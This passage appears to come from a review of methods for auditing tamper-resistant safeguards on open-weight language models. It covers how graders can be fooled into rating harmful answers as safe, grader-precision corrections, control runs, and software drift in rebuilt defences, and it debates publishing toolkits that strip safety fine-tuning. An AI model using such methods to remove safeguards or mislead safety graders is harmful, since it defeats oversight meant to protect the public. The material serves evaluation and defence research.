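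Some text can fool a grader. *A Coin Flip for Safety* cites one study in which specially constructed inputs made graders classify every harmful answer as safe, and another in which adding an apology to the start of an answer shifted graders' preferences by up to 98%. Neither study was about tampering, but the second suggests how a defence could be rated as more effective than it is. If safety training left a model apologising before it complied with harmful requests, a grader might rate its answers as safe because of the apology.

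The researchers propose correcting the reported success rate of an attack by the grader's precision, which is the share of answers it flags that people also judge harmful:

corrected rate = reported rate × precision

If a grader flags 60% of attacks as successful but human raters agree with only 40% of those flags, the corrected success rate is 24%. This correction removes false alarms but doesn't add harmful answers the grader missed, so it can make a model look too safe. The grader's precision, 40% in this example, also has to be measured on answers like those in the audit, because graders' accuracy varied with the model and the attack. Nobody seems to have published a similar set of human ratings for models damaged by fine-tuning.

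Control runs can catch many of these faults:

| Control run | Expected result | Likely fault otherwise |
|---|---|---|
| Undefended model, no attack | Refuses most harmful requests | The grader sees harm that isn't there, or the tester loaded the wrong file |
| Undefended model, attacked | Answers most of them | The attack doesn't work |
| Answers already rated by people | Scores close to people's ratings | The grader has changed or doesn't suit this kind of text |

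The second control, running the attack on an undefended model, is especially important. If an attack fails on the defended model, the defence may be strong or the attack may be faulty, and the control helps auditors tell which.

Controls can also cancel part of the grader's error. Let h₀ be the true harmfulness of the undefended model after an attack, h₁ that of the defended model, and b₀ and b₁ the grader's errors on each. The measured difference is

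(h₀ + b₀) − (h₁ + b₁) = (h₀ − h₁) + (b₀ − b₁)

If the errors are equal, they cancel, and the auditor gets the true effect of the defence. But they may well be unequal when the defence has changed how the model writes, and they don't cancel when the auditor compares a single score with a fixed pass mark.

Test questions can leak into training data. Most of the questions used to test RepNoise also appeared in the data used to build and attack it. Wallace and colleagues separated their hacking challenges more carefully, training on one group, using another to decide when to stop, and saving the professional-level ones for the final result. They also removed a few challenges that appeared in more than one collection. An outside auditor can't remove overlaps with the developer's training data, which is usually private. The best alternative is to write some new questions and keep them secret until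 the audit is over.

Software changes can go unnoticed. A library replaced the random seeds chosen for the defence TAR, and the results still looked normal. A defence can also change when someone else rebuilds it. The code published with another defence, T-Vaccine, includes a version of TAR that simulates attacks of one training step, whereas the original simulates 64. A table of results that lists only "TAR" wouldn't show which version was tested.

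A rebuilt defence might fail only because it is a bad copy, so Hossain and colleagues tested the seven they had rebuilt. For four of them, they checked only that a defended model resisted attack better than an undefended one. They compared the other three with the inventors' published results or code. Their T-Vaccine had a harmfulness rate of 7%, somewhat better than the 15% its inventors had reported. Their SDD gave results similar but not identical to the published ones. They found no benefit from RSN-Tune, a defence that retrains the parts of a model most involved in refusal, with either their own version or its inventors' code. The team also compared marking MMLU-Pro answers with a simple program and with a language model. The two methods agreed 98.4% of the time, and the difference mattered only for TAR.

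Auditors can detect hidden changes more easily if they record the version of every program and the checksum of every model, test file and local grader. But an auditor who keeps PyTorch 2.5.1 to reproduce an old result also keeps its security flaw, so old software should run only on an isolated machine.

None of these records would reveal a fault that was there from the start. To find one, another team has to repeat the test, preferably with different software. If everyone used *TamperBench*, a mistake in its code would give everyone the same wrong answer, and their agreement would look like confirmation. Dahlgren and Muhamed's separately published framework, *TamperTest*, is therefore useful, even though their scoring method has problems.

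### Whether to publish the tools

Software that tests whether a safeguard can be removed has to be able to remove it. Dombrowski and colleagues published their software to save researchers work and to make developers more accountable. They had found no sign that the leading developers of open models tested how their models behave without safeguards, and a public toolkit makes it harder for developers to claim that such tests are too difficult. Hossain and colleagues argue that research on tamper resistance has a "crisis of reproducible and realistic evaluation", because each team chooses its own attacks and measures. Shared tools allow fairer comparisons. Public code also lets critics find mistakes, as they did with TAR.

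A toolkit may be more useful to an attacker than the papers it draws on, because it collects scattered methods in working order and may also search for the most damaging version of an attack. Someone who couldn't reproduce a research paper might still be able to run the toolkit. *TamperBench* doesn't discuss this risk. Dombrowski and colleagues address hazardous information but not the possible use of their toolkit to remove a model's safeguards for harmful ends.

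The usual justification for publishing security flaws is also weaker for open-weight models. When researchers report a flaw in PyTorch, its developers can fix it and users can install the new version. If researchers publish an attack on an open-weight model, nobody can repair the copies people have already downloaded. Publication can still help developers of later models and warn businesses not to rely on the safeguard.

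Supporters of publication can reply that skilled attackers don't need the toolkit, and that unskilled ones can download a model whose safety fine-tuning somebody else has already removed. This is a good argument about older models, but it is weaker for a new one, because easy-to-use tools may shorten the time before someone publishes the first such copy.

Auditors could release the graders, harmless test questions, control runs and results to everyone, and share the attack software only with vetted testers. Everyone else would then have to trust those testers, and any vetting scheme is likely to favour people at well-known institutions. The case for publishing attacks that only remove refusals is strong, because the methods are already so widely available that secrecy probably protects very little. The case is much weaker for training methods and data that give a model new dangerous skills,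 because fewer people could reproduce them on their own. OpenAI's approach of describing such an attack in general terms and withholding the model seems right for these.

The disagreement is partly about facts that nobody appears to have measured. Researchers could count the models stripped of safety fine-tuning on hosting sites before and after a toolkit is released, and ask their makers which software they used. An increase might not be due to the toolkit, since the number of open models is rising anyway, and the count would miss private copies.
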